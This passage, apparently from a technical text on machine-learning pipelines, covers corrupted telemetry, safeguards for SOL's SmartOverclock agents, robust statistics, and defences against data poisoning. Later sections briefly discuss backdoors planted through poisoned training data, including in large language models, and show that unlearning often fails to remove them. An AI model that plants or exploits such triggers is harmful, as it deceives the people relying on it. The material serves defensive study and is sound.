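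If rejected records are set aside, mistakes can be reversed. For example, if a rule rejects readings from a new type of processor because nobody has updated the list, an engineer can correct the list and return the records to the training data. A cloud server may not have room to keep them, since the memory scans mentioned earlier would fill 144 GB a day for a single virtual machine. Storing a count of rejections for each rule and a small sample of the rejected readings takes far less space, and engineers can still see which rule is failing.

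Filling gaps with the mean keeps the records but makes the data look less varied than they are. If a fifth of a field's values are missing at random and the pipeline fills them this way, the variance falls by a fifth. A later check that flags values too many standard deviations from the mean will then raise more false alarms.

### Old and missing values

The last good value is a reasonable substitute for a missing reading of a large room's temperature, but not of the IPS of a workload that alternates between computing and idling. If readings stop just as a job ends, the agent will keep receiving the high IPS of the computing phase and may overclock an idle machine until the readings resume.

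One remedy is to set a maximum age for each field. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a data-centre pipeline that interpolates from the last good value when a quantity changes slowly, but treats any value past its maximum age as stale. The response to a stale value depends on how critical the field is. If the field has no safe substitute, such as the alarm state of a network link that may be switching to its backup, the pipeline signals the program that assigns work to stop optimising until fresh data arrive.

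In the tutorial *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) warns against silent gaps that leave an optimiser checking its limits against assumed values. Cruzes wants each value to carry a timestamp and a flag showing whether it is a recent measurement, a forecast estimate, or a cautious bound that the pipeline substituted because it had no recent measurement.

A model can also use this information directly. Darvishi (2026), in *From Sensors to Silicon*, proposes a system that diagnoses faults in small devices running AI models. For each field it computes

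age = current time − time of the last measurement

valid = 1 if the age is within the field's limit and the source marked the reading as good, otherwise 0

The diagnostic model receives each reading's value, validity and age as separate inputs, so it can distinguish a true zero from a missing reading. During training, the system hides random groups of readings so that the model learns to work without them.

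In the overload model from earlier, if the pipeline writes 0 for a missing latency, the score is −3 and the model returns a 5% probability of overload, as it would for a very fast server. Suppose the model also has a feature that is 1 when the latency is missing. If 27% of the servers with missing latencies turn out to be overloaded, training will give this feature a weight of about 2, which raises the score to −1 and the probability to the correct 27%.

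That weight is right only while readings go missing for the same reasons as before. If they used to go missing because busy servers delayed their collectors, a gap was a sign of overload. If a faulty network switch then starts losing readings at random, the model will overestimate the risk for every server behind it. Hiding readings at random during training doesn't prepare a model for this change, because the gaps it creates are unrelated to the server's state.

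### Skipping a day's training

When a fault affects much of a batch, the pipeline can skip retraining and keep the older model. If a check blocks retraining on a random share q of days, and a model trained the night before counts as one day old, the model in use will be 1 ÷ (1 − q) days old on average. That is about 1.05 days if the check blocks one day in 20, and five days if it blocks four days in five. A strict check could easily block retraining that often in a pipeline where some features are always broken.

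Whether to block training on a given day depends on how often the alerts are right. The expected loss from training on a flagged batch is the damage a bad batch would do multiplied by the probability that the batch is bad. Blocking is better when this exceeds the loss from letting the model age another day. In the earlier example of a check with 9 correct alerts and 15 false ones, the probability is 37.5%. If a bad batch would lose 10% of clicks and a day's ageing would lose 1%, the expected loss from training is 3.75%, so blocking is better.

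Blocking suspect data is harder to justify for news. At MSN, a policy trained without one day's data got 27% fewer clicks than one trained with it. With the same alerts, blocking would be worthwhile only if a bad batch reduced clicks by more than 72%.

Blocking is less attractive when a fault lasts a long time, because the model keeps getting older until somebody repairs the source. The team may do better to retrain without the broken feature, or only on records that the fault didn't affect. The second option is safe only if those records resemble the ones left out.

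### When discarding biases the data

Discarding a random 5% of records does little harm beyond slightly shrinking the dataset. Discarding records does more harm when their chance of being discarded depends on the quantity the model is meant to learn.

Suppose a company compares two versions of a calling app on 1,000 calls each. In both, 98% of successful calls send a record. Failed calls send one less often, because the network failure that ended the call may also block the record. In the new version, more calls fail and fewer of the failed calls send a record.

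| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that fail | 100 | 120 |
| Share of failed calls that report | 50% | 30% |
| Records from failed calls | 50 | 36 |
| Records from successful calls | 882 | 862 |
| Failure rate in the data | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| True failure rate | 10% | 12% |

The new version is worse, but the data show an improvement of about a quarter. If r is the probability that a record survives, the size of the error in an average is

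average of surviving records − true average = covariance of the value and r ÷ average of r

For the old version, the covariance is −0.043 and the average of r is 0.932, so the measured failure rate is 4.6 percentage points too low. The number of calls doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them wouldn't change this error.

A validation rule can have the same effect on records that do arrive. If a crash prevents the app from writing a call's duration, a rule that rejects records without a duration will remove the crashed calls. Each rejection is correct because the record is incomplete, but the remaining data make the app look more reliable than it is.

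A model that predicts failure from other features is a little safer than a plain average. It can tolerate losing more calls from slow networks than from fast ones, provided that network speed is one of its features and that, at any given speed, failed calls report as often as successful ones. It will have fewer examples from slow networks, but their failure rate will be right. The second condition doesn't hold when the failure itself stops the report.

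### Lost telemetry at Skype

Microsoft met this problem in Skype, its calling service. *Trustworthy Experimentation Under Telemetry Loss* (Gupchup, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a new screen for rating calls, in which ratings rose by a surprising 8%. The engineers then found that a bug had stopped the new screen from submitting poor ratings, creating a 13% difference in telemetry loss between the two groups. When they fixed the bug and repeated the experiment, they found no statistical difference between the screens.

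Telemetry can also be lost without a bug. A phone may close the app before it has saved its telemetry, or the app may run out of storage and drop records. Skype also held telemetry back during calls to leave bandwidth for the call. Most of these problems are more common on cheap phones and poor networks, where calls are also worse. In another experiment, on video over slow connections, some settings exposed users to harder conditions and therefore to more loss. The loss rates of the best and worst groups differed by only 0.7%, but the researchers still considered the comparison invalid.

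Equal loss rates aren't enough to make a comparison safe either. Gupchup and colleagues model the difference between the true effect of a change and the effect visible in the data, which works out as

true effect − visible effect = b × (loss rate in new group − loss rate in old group) + d × loss rate in new group

Here b is how much the lost records differ from the received ones in the old group, and d is how much more the change affects the lost records than the received ones. Unequal loss rates are fairly easy to detect, but the received data contain no information about d, because it concerns users whose records never arrived.

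In a test of a new video decoder, both groups lost over 10% of their video records, and the remaining data showed almost no change in how long the video froze. The researchers simulated the missing calls, assuming they resembled the worst tenth of those on record. Overall, freezing would have fallen by 2.47% if the decoder had helped the missing calls by an extra 5%, and risen by 2.43% if it had harmed them by as much. With about 30 million observations in each group, both results would have been statistically significant, so the researchers called the experiment inconclusive.

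A standard correction for missing records is to give more weight to records from groups that report less often. For example, if users on slow networks send half their records, each of those records would count twice. Gupchup and colleagues found this impractical for Skype because the app often couldn't measure the network well when conditions were worst. Reweighting also can't correct for a group whose records are all lost when the app crashes.

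After further simulations, they set a target of at most 5% loss, which they judged low enough for most Skype experiments to reach the same decision as with complete data. The target applies only when both groups lose records at a similar rate. It also depends on how bad the missing calls really were, so another product would need its own figure.

Missing records can't be counted directly, but there are two ways to estimate how many were lost. One method compares the records from users' devices with the server's own list of calls. Another numbers the records on each device, so if numbers 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12 arrive, one record out of six is missing. The first method misses calls that never reached the server, and the second misses any records lost after the last one that arrives. On more than a billion established calls, the two estimates differed by less than 0.5%.

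A team that discards records itself has an easier task because it can count them. If it rejects records from slow servers or failed requests much more often than other records, the rejection rule is probably biasing the data.

### Capped readings in SmartHarvest

SmartHarvest, the agent that lends out idle cores, also discards data based on the quantity it is trying to learn, but doing so improves the results. It rejects readings from periods when the customer used every available core, which are often the periods of highest demand.

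Unlike in the Skype case, these readings contain the wrong number for predicting how many cores a customer needs. Suppose a customer with eight cores needs six, but the agent has lent out four. The customer can use only the remaining four, so the counter records four. If the model learns from this reading, it will probably predict four the next time a similar pattern occurs. The agent would then lend out four cores again, which would cause another reading of four and make its decision look correct.

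Discarding the reading breaks this loop, so the rule cut the increase in customers' slowest response times from as much as 40% to well below 10%. Some bias probably remains because the remaining data contain too few bursts of high demand. The agent can get a true reading of a burst only when the customer has spare cores. For example, if the agent returns all eight cores and the customer uses six, the counter records six and the model can learn from that reading.

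In principle, the agent could also keep the capped reading and treat it as a lower limit of four on demand. That would preserve more information, but it needs a learning method that accepts limits as well as exact values.

### SOL's control loop

SOL requires developers to write a response to each kind of failure before their agent can run. For the SmartOverclock agent, SOL validates ten counter readings each second and adds those that pass to the data the model uses. Once there are enough valid readings, SOL updates the model and uses it to predict the best frequency for the next second.

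If SOL doesn't get enough valid readings before the time limit, it skips the update and sends a cautious default prediction in place of the model's. Suppose the agent needs eight valid readings out of ten. If 5% of readings are bad at random, it will fall short in about 1% of seconds. If half are bad, it will fall short in about 95% of seconds, and the model will have almost no influence on the processor.

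SOL also assesses the model at regular intervals, because some bad data pass validation and some workloads are too irregular to learn. SmartOverclock compares the reward observed while overclocking with the reward expected at the nominal frequency. If the average difference over the last ten seconds is too small, SOL replaces the model's choices with the nominal 1.5 GHz. The model keeps learning and the agent keeps trying random frequencies, so SOL can return to using the model's choices if they improve.

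A separate acting loop sets the processor's frequency in its own thread. Collecting data and training take much more computation than changing a setting, so a busy server is likely to delay the model first. Each prediction has an expiry time, after which the acting loop must not use it. Default predictions expire too, since some also rely on recent telemetry. If SmartOverclock's acting loop receives no valid prediction for five seconds, it sets the processor to 1.5 GHz.

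The last step is to assess the effect of the agent's actions without relying on the model. SmartOverclock computes

useful share = (unhalted cycles − stalled cycles) ÷ total cycles

This is roughly the fraction of cycles in which the cores were neither idle nor waiting. The agent takes the 90th percentile of this share over the past 100 seconds. If the result is below a threshold, the agent returns to 1.5 GHz and stops acting until activity picks up. A short pause doesn't trigger this restriction, and a little over ten seconds of activity is enough to lift it.

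The other two agents follow the same sequence with different checks and fallbacks.

| Step | SmartHarvest | SmartMemory |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a bad model | Its predictions too often leave customers without idle cores | It misses over 25% of memory accesses in a closely watched sample |
| Default prediction | Lend out fewer cores | Move only the coldest 5% of memory, instead of all but the busiest part |
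| No prediction arrives | Return all cores after 100 milliseconds | Leave memory where it is |
| Sign of harm | Customers' work waits too long for a core | Over 20% of accesses go to slow memory |
| Response to harm | Return all cores | Move the 100 busiest blocks back to fast memory |

Developers also have to write a clean-up function that stops the agent and restores normal settings. Operations engineers can run this function at any time, even if the agent has crashed, without knowing how the agent works.

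A single fault could defeat more than one of these layers. Suppose a counter starts to include the instructions of an idle loop, as in the earlier example. Overclocking an idle machine would then raise its recorded IPS, so the model would pass its assessment. The final check might also pass, because a core running a loop is neither halted nor stalled. A direct measurement of power would be less vulnerable to this error. The expiry times have a separate weakness, because Wang and colleagues rely on the system clock being accurate.

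A fallback can also hide a fault. If a driver update makes every reading fail validation, SmartOverclock will stay at 1.5 GHz indefinitely. That is safe, but customers lose the entire benefit of overclocking and no error appears. An alert when an agent has used its default for more than, say, an hour would reveal the problem.

### Tests of the safeguards

Wang and colleagues tested the model assessment by breaking SmartOverclock's model so that it always chose the highest frequency. On a workload that spent its time waiting for the disk, the broken model increased power draw by 268% compared with a working model. With the assessment switched on, the increase was 18%. The broken model did well on a key-value server that always benefits from overclocking, but it would have kept choosing the highest frequency if the workload had changed.

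To test the separate acting loop, the researchers delayed the model for 30 seconds just as a batch of work finished. An agent that waited for the model kept the idle processor overclocked for the whole delay and used 36% more power. The agent with the separate loop stopped waiting after five seconds and used 3% more. For SmartHarvest, a one-second delay raised customers' slowest response times by up to 30% if the agent waited. The separate loop returned the cores, which cut the effect to as little as a third of its size.

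SmartMemory provides the best evidence that the layers complement each other. Its test workload ran for 150 seconds and slept for 80, which made the workload's memory use hard to learn. The goal was for at least 80% of memory accesses to go to fast memory. The agent met this goal 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% of the time with all of them.

The check for harm reacted immediately to sudden shifts in the workload. But when the model was wrong for a long period, that check alone took several minutes to repair the damage, because it could act only after accesses had slowed. The model assessment prevented this damage by rejecting the predictions before the agent used them.

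All these tests ran on one server, with faults that the researchers chose and often timed for the worst moment. The tests are good evidence that the safeguards work against the failures they were designed for, but they don't show how often such failures occur on Azure or how well the thresholds would suit untested workloads.

### Fallbacks and guardrails in other systems

*A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric for Near-Real-Time, Cloud-Replicated Closed-Loop Manufacturing Process Control* (2026) describes software that adjusts machine settings in production processes such as extrusion. Each data source sends a heartbeat, a short signal that it is still running, every second or two. The software rejects readings that are too old, because acting on data from two seconds ago can be worse than doing nothing. If the heartbeat stops or too many values are missing, the software disengages and the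 machine's own controller takes over. That controller also enforces safety limits that the software can't override.

Operating systems need a similar arrangement if learned models are to make decisions such as which program runs next. Kernel developers have reasons to resist such models: a model may make an unsafe decision on an input unlike its training data, it takes up processor time, and its decisions are hard to explain. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails that a framework compiles into monitors that can run inside the kernel. For SmartOverclock, a guardrail might require any virtual machine that has been idle for ten seconds to run at 1.5 GHz, whatever the model predicts.

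The proposal by Saxena and colleagues outlines basic ideas and possible solutions, so it is much less mature than SOL. A monitor running in the kernel could react quickly, but its checks would use processor time. A guardrail that reads the same faulty counter as the model will be just as wrong, so it should use a different measurement where possible.

Guardrails also have to include an action. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) proposes contracts for machine-learning applications that combine conditions on inputs and outputs with corrective actions. Additional models estimate the probability that the application has broken a condition, and a wrapper around the original model carries out the response. The probability is useful because many checks can't be conclusive. A system might log a batch that is 20% likely to be bad but reject one that is 95% likely to be bad.

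Cloudflare's new proxy crashed because its code did not handle a failed check on the feature file. Keeping the previous file and alerting an engineer would have been safer. A check needs a defined response to failure before it is deployed, because there may be no time to choose one when the check fails.

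## Limiting the harm of bad records that pass the checks

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no system can detect all invalid data in advance, so some bad records will get past the checks and fallbacks and reach the learning rule. Robust statistics, which studies estimation from partly wrong data, offers rules that limit how much these records can change the result.

The usual starting point is Huber's contamination model, named after the statistician Peter Huber. Each record comes from the true source with probability 1 − ε and from some other source with probability ε:

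observed distribution = (1 − ε) × true distribution + ε × arbitrary distribution

The bad records can be huge, constant or carefully chosen, and the learner doesn't know which ones they are. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a stronger contamination model, in which an adversary inspects all n records and replaces any εn of them. This lets the adversary also remove the most informative good records, much as a crash removes the records of failed calls.

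### Mean, median and trimmed mean

Suppose 99 readings are 10 and one is 10,000. The mean is 109.9, but the median is still 10. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the lowest and highest readings before averaging, is also 10 if it drops five from each end. The table shows what happens as more of the 100 readings become 10,000.

| Bad readings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
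| 1 | 109.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 609.4 | 121 | 10 |
| 51 | 5,104.9 | 5,116 | 10,000 |

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can drive it arbitrarily far from the truth. It is practically zero for the mean, because one large enough reading can move the mean anywhere. It is about 5% for this trimmed mean and 50% for the median. No rule that treats all readings alike can do better than 50%, because a bad majority could look exactly like good data.

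An estimate can be wrong even when the share of bad readings is below its breakdown point. Suppose good readings are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and 10% of all readings are bad and very high. The median rises from 10 to 11.1. With 40% bad readings, the median rises to 16.7, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't bring it back down.

The breakdown point is also a poor guide for fields with only two values. When Zhu and colleagues tested ways of filling gaps in training data, the median did worse than the mean. Suppose a column has 52 ones and 48 zeros, and a fault deletes ten of the ones. The median drops from 1 to 0, while the mean falls only from 0.52 to 0.47.

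### Robust estimates in Q-learning

*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) proves that ordinary Q-learning settles on the wrong values when some rewards are corrupt. In the earlier example of misread rewards, the estimate averaged 50.95 instead of 1. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, replace the latest reward in the update with a trimmed mean of all the rewards recorded for that state and action. A trimmed mean can occasionally be far off by chance, so their algorithm also rejects any outside a range that narrows as data accumulate.

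After T steps, the remaining error is of order 1/√T + √ε, where ε is the contamination share. More data shrink the first term but not the second. Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √ε in this setting. Cutting the contamination share from 1% to 0.01% therefore reduces the second term only tenfold.

The algorithm in Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, also tolerates wrong readings of the next state. It collects a batch of data before each update, which makes the update less noisy. To estimate a mean from M readings, it uses half of them to set a lower and an upper cut-off. It then averages the other half, after moving any value beyond a cut-off to that cut-off. With probability at least 1 − δ,

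error ≤ C × σ × (√ε + √(log(8/δ) ÷ M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the good readings and C is a constant. If all good readings lie in a known range of width R, the range itself can supply the cut-offs, and the bound becomes

error ≤ c × R × (ε + √(log(8/δ) ÷ M))

with another constant c. SmartOverclock has a known range, from 0 to 9.2 billion instructions per second in the earlier example. Although ε is smaller than √ε, R is usually much larger than σ. If the good readings had a standard deviation of 0.5 billion, the known range would give the better bound only for ε below about 0.3%, ignoring the constants and assuming plenty of data.

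Setting cut-offs from the data requires an estimate of ε, which teams rarely have, and the method works only if ε is below about 8%. It also clips heavily, moving the lowest 12% and the highest 12% of readings to the cut-offs when ε = 1% and the batch is large.

Robust estimates also adapt more slowly to real changes. Suppose an agent estimates the value of each frequency as the median of its last 100 rewards, and a customer's new job lowers the true reward at one frequency from 1 to 0.5. The median stays at 1 until about half of those 100 rewards date from after the change. If the agent tries that frequency only at random, about once every 30 seconds, this takes about 25 minutes.

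### Robust losses and clipping

A model trained by squared error has a loss of e² ÷ 2 for a prediction error e, so a record's influence on the model grows in proportion to its error. The Huber loss is the same for small errors but grows only linearly beyond a threshold h:

loss = e² ÷ 2 if |e| ≤ h, otherwise h × (|e| − h ÷ 2)

This limits the influence of any one error to h. With h = 1, the best estimate for the 99 readings of 10 and one of 10,000 is 10.01. In the Q-learning example, with the error limited to 1, a misread reward of 1,000 raises the estimate from 1 to 1.1 instead of to 100.9. If 5% of rewards are bad, the estimate averages about 1.05.

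Clipping the rewards themselves has a similar effect. If the agent treats every reward above 2 as 2, the average with 5% bad rewards is again 1.05. But the limit has to suit every workload. If the limit were 1 and the true rewards for 1.9 GHz and 2.3 GHz were 1.2 and 1.4, the agent would receive 1 for both and couldn't learn which was better.

Limiting the error doesn't help when the fault is in a feature. In the overload model, the error can't exceed 1, but the update multiplies it by the latency, so a latency of 100,000 still did great damage. Gradient clipping limits the whole product. The gradient contains the slope of the loss for each parameter, and the rule is

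clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, limit ÷ length of gradient)

With a limit of 300 and the same learning rate of one millionth, no record can change the weight by more than 0.0003. The record in microseconds would lower the weight from 0.02 to 0.0197 instead of to −0.08. But 67 such records in a row would still bring the weight to about zero.

Training code usually clips the average gradient of a small group of records rather than each record's gradient. If one record in a group of 100 has a gradient of magnitude 100,000, it dominates the average, and clipping then shortens the update but leaves it pointing in the wrong direction.

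Gradient clipping doesn't reliably protect a model from wrong labels, such as a healthy server labelled as overloaded. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) cites a 2020 finding by Menon and colleagues that clipping alone doesn't make neural networks robust to wrong labels. Menon and colleagues' alternative, as described in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024), limits the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted probability.

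A classifier's usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the recorded outcome. The slope of this loss has size 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. If training caps that size at 10, the influence on the model's score of a record whose outcome had a predicted probability of 1% falls from 0.99 to about 0.1. Records that contradict the model most strongly therefore have little influence, even if they are correct.

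More recently, *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) found a benefit from ordinary clipping. The experiment used a training method that estimates gradients from changes in the loss, with between 0% and 90% of the training data deliberately mislabelled. Clipping improved test accuracy with up to 40% wrong labels, but the advantage disappeared at 50%. It clipped the mislabelled examples much more often than the others. The paper suggests that clipping also reduces the weight of ambiguous examples. The result is compatible with Menon and colleagues' finding, because clipping can reduce harm in one experiment without guaranteeing a limit on it.

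### Removing records with outlying gradients

Clipping works less well when the bad records agree with one another. Diakonikolas and colleagues explain that correlated outliers often have a lower loss than the good data, because the model has already fitted them. A rule that looks for large losses would then keep the bad records and discard good ones. Their algorithm, Sever, looks for unusual gradients instead:

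1. Train the model on all the records.
2. Compute each record's gradient at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its component in that direction.
5. If the total of the scores is too high, draw a random cut-off between zero and the highest score, remove the records at or above it, and train again.

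Bad records can move the parameters far only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Such gradients create the high variation in step 3. The random cut-off makes records with higher scores more likely to be removed. A record with half the highest score has a 50% chance of removal in each round.

Sever guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that small changes to the final parameters would barely reduce the average loss on good data. The remaining slope is of order σ√ε, plus any imprecision in the training method, where σ bounds how much the good records' gradients vary in any direction. The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, whereas most natural methods get worse as models get larger.

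The guarantee holds only if the good data have few extreme gradients and σ is suitable. It is also weaker for neural networks than for simpler models such as logistic regression, because a neural network's training can reach a point where small changes to the parameters don't help even though very different parameters would do much better.

In a spam-filtering test with 1% bad records, Sever had a test error of about 7%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other methods and 3% on clean data. In a drug-design test with 10% bad records, its mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. These experiments only added bad records, although the theory also covers replacing good ones.

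### Voting over separate parts of the data

Another approach limits how many models a bad record can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training record to one of k parts using a hash function, a fixed calculation on the record's contents. It trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every prediction. Adding or removing one record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

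Suppose 50 models vote 35 to 15 that a server is healthy. Each switched vote narrows the lead by two, so nine added or removed records can at most produce a vote of 26 to 24. Ten could produce a tie, which a fixed rule then has to break. In general,

guaranteed number of changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering a record counts as removing one and adding another, and the new version may fall into a different part. The guarantee of nine changes therefore covers only four altered records. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seeds.

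Accuracy falls because each model learns from a fraction of the data. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

| Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote is wrong on over half of them |

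Handwritten digits are easier to learn from few examples, and 1,200 models trained on about 50 images each reached 95.9% accuracy. The guarantee covered 448 changes for at least half of the test images.

If only the labels can be wrong, all the models can safely learn general visual features from the full set of unlabelled images. With this approach, a vote of 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 wrong labels for at least half of the test images. Telemetry faults usually affect the input features, so this version would help less often.

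*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later improved the guarantees by reusing each record in several models in a controlled way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is close to the best possible defence, but the argument depends on an unproven conjecture and on using the most data-efficient learning method.

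According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), voting also protects against backdoors that depend on poisoned training data. It would be impractical for large language models, because a guarantee against the 250 planted documents in the experiment described earlier would require a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained models.

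### When one bug corrupts a whole slice

The voting guarantee assumes that few records are bad, and the Q-learning results assume that each record goes wrong independently. Telemetry faults often break both assumptions. Suppose 5% of one server's readings are bad over a day. If the bad readings are scattered at random, the median of the last 100 readings will almost never be wrong, but if they all come from a 72-minute driver failure, it will be wrong for most of that time.

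The share of bad records also depends on which data a model uses. If a driver update corrupts the readings from 2% of servers, ε is 2% for a model trained on the whole fleet but 100% for a SmartOverclock agent on one of those servers, which is far above any breakdown point.

Voting has the same difficulty. In a fleet of 10,000 servers, the update would affect 200, each sending thousands of records. Assigning records to models by a hash of the whole record would spread the bad ones over all 50 models, so about 2% of each model's training data would be bad.

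Assigning records by server would be safer, because a faulty server could then affect only one model, however many bad records it sent. The vote of 35 to 15 would then withstand up to nine faulty servers. But records from 200 faulty servers would still reach nearly all 50 models. Assigning records by driver version would confine the fault to one model, but each model would then be trained on only one kind of server.

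Robust methods can also discard rare but true records. If the reading of 10,000 in the first example is a real ten-second wait, recorded in milliseconds, then the average of 109.9 is correct and the median of 10 hides the wait. Sever could remove the records from the 1% of servers with failing disks, because their gradients may be large and point the same way. The values alone don't show whether such records are real or faulty, so a team should keep a sample of what the method removes and check whether the records share a driver version or a customer.

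Experiments with systematic errors support this caution. Zhu and colleagues deleted values from a census dataset used to predict income, then trained a logistic regression model with BoostClean, an automated data-cleaning method. They measured AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

| Share of records affected | Worst of 100 random patterns | Worst pattern found by search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
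| 30% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Randomly missing values did almost no harm even when they affected half of the records, but values missing in a systematic pattern from 10% of records removed most of the model's ability to rank people by income. Wrong labels and selective loss of records were even more harmful. On an employee-resignation dataset, either fault in 25% of records brought the score below 0.45 with every cleaning method tested.

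Methods that adapt the cleaning to the model often did better, but none was best in every case. Random forests, which average many decision trees, were more robust than single trees or neural networks. The most harmful error patterns typically depended on the outcome. Most software bugs are probably milder, but a bug that loses the records of failed calls also produces errors that depend on the outcome. Tests with random errors can therefore make a pipeline look much safer than it is.

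### Rolling back and retraining

If a fault has already damaged a model, the team needs to know which versions are affected. Data lineage, a record of which data trained which model, helps identify them. For each version, a useful record includes the dates and sources of the data, the versions of the code and field definitions, and any earlier model whose parameters it started from. The team also needs the stored models.

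Suppose a pipeline trains a model every evening on the last seven days of data, and a field was wrong from 3 to 7 March. A team that discovers this on the morning of 8 March can use the lineage to identify the five affected models and immediately restore the last clean one, from 2 March.

That evening, the usual seven-day window would still contain five bad days. The pipeline should instead train on 8 March and the six days before the fault. If each new model starts from the previous one's parameters, it should start from the model of 2 March, because the bad data affected the parameters of every later model.

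Repairing the data is sometimes better than leaving out the dates. If the field had switched from milliseconds to seconds, the team could multiply the affected values by 1,000 and keep all seven days. This is possible only if the company still has the original records. Lineage should also cover the model's predictions, because other models may have trained on them.

Rollback is less useful for an online learner like SmartOverclock, whose estimates from last week may describe a job that the customer no longer runs. Resetting the agent is simple and does little harm, because it can keep the processor at the default 1.5 GHz while it relearns.

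Lineage can't identify the bad records if nobody knows when the fault began. *Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a method that can start from as few as one wrong prediction and trace it back to training records. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training record contributed to a model's behaviour. Retraining without the records it identified removed the effects of several kinds of deliberate poisoning. The method was designed for attacks, so it is less clear how well it would trace an ordinary logging fault.

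### Removing records without full retraining

For some models, removing a record's influence is simple arithmetic. The 100 readings in the first example add up to 10,990. Subtracting the bad reading leaves 990, and dividing by 99 gives the correct mean of 10. Google's CPI system could correct its means and standard deviations in a similar way if it kept the sums and counts used to compute them.

Voting models also allow the effect of bad records to be removed exactly. If all the bad records went to one of 50 parts, retraining that part's model without them gives the same result as if they had never existed, provided that training is repeatable.

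This shortcut doesn't work for a single neural network, because each record's effect depends on the parameters that earlier records produced. Machine unlearning methods try to adjust the trained parameters so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports a large recovery in accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the influence of wrong labels, even when half of the training data was mislabeled.

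More recent evaluations are less encouraging. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on the same dataset, assuming that the team had identified every bad record. PGU, which appears to be the method from the 2023 paper, failed to maintain the model's accuracy when the number of wrong labels to remove rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Results varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing unlearning methods failed to remove the effects of several types of poisoning. Poisoning is a demanding test of unlearning because the poisoned records are designed to change how a model behaves. *Position* (2026) argues that this makes it a more informative test than checking whether a model still reproduces particular outputs.

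The effects of bad records are harder to remove when only some of the records have been identified, and even full retraining may fail. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then retrained the model without 80% of the manipulated records. This didn't remove the effects of the manipulation. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that the remaining poisoned records teach the new model the same trigger.

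When only some of the bad records are known, an unlearning method can occasionally do better than retraining. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the bad records, removed one kind of backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned data were known. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. But these successes don't seem to generalise. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that existing methods degrade rapidly when the team has identified less than 80% of the bad records.

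If records include a driver version and a date, the team can list every record affected by a telemetry fault, which makes these faults easier to trace than poisoning. For a model that retrains every night, leaving those records out of the next run is simpler and more reliable than unlearning. Approximate unlearning is more attractive for a model that takes weeks to train, but even there, Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining.
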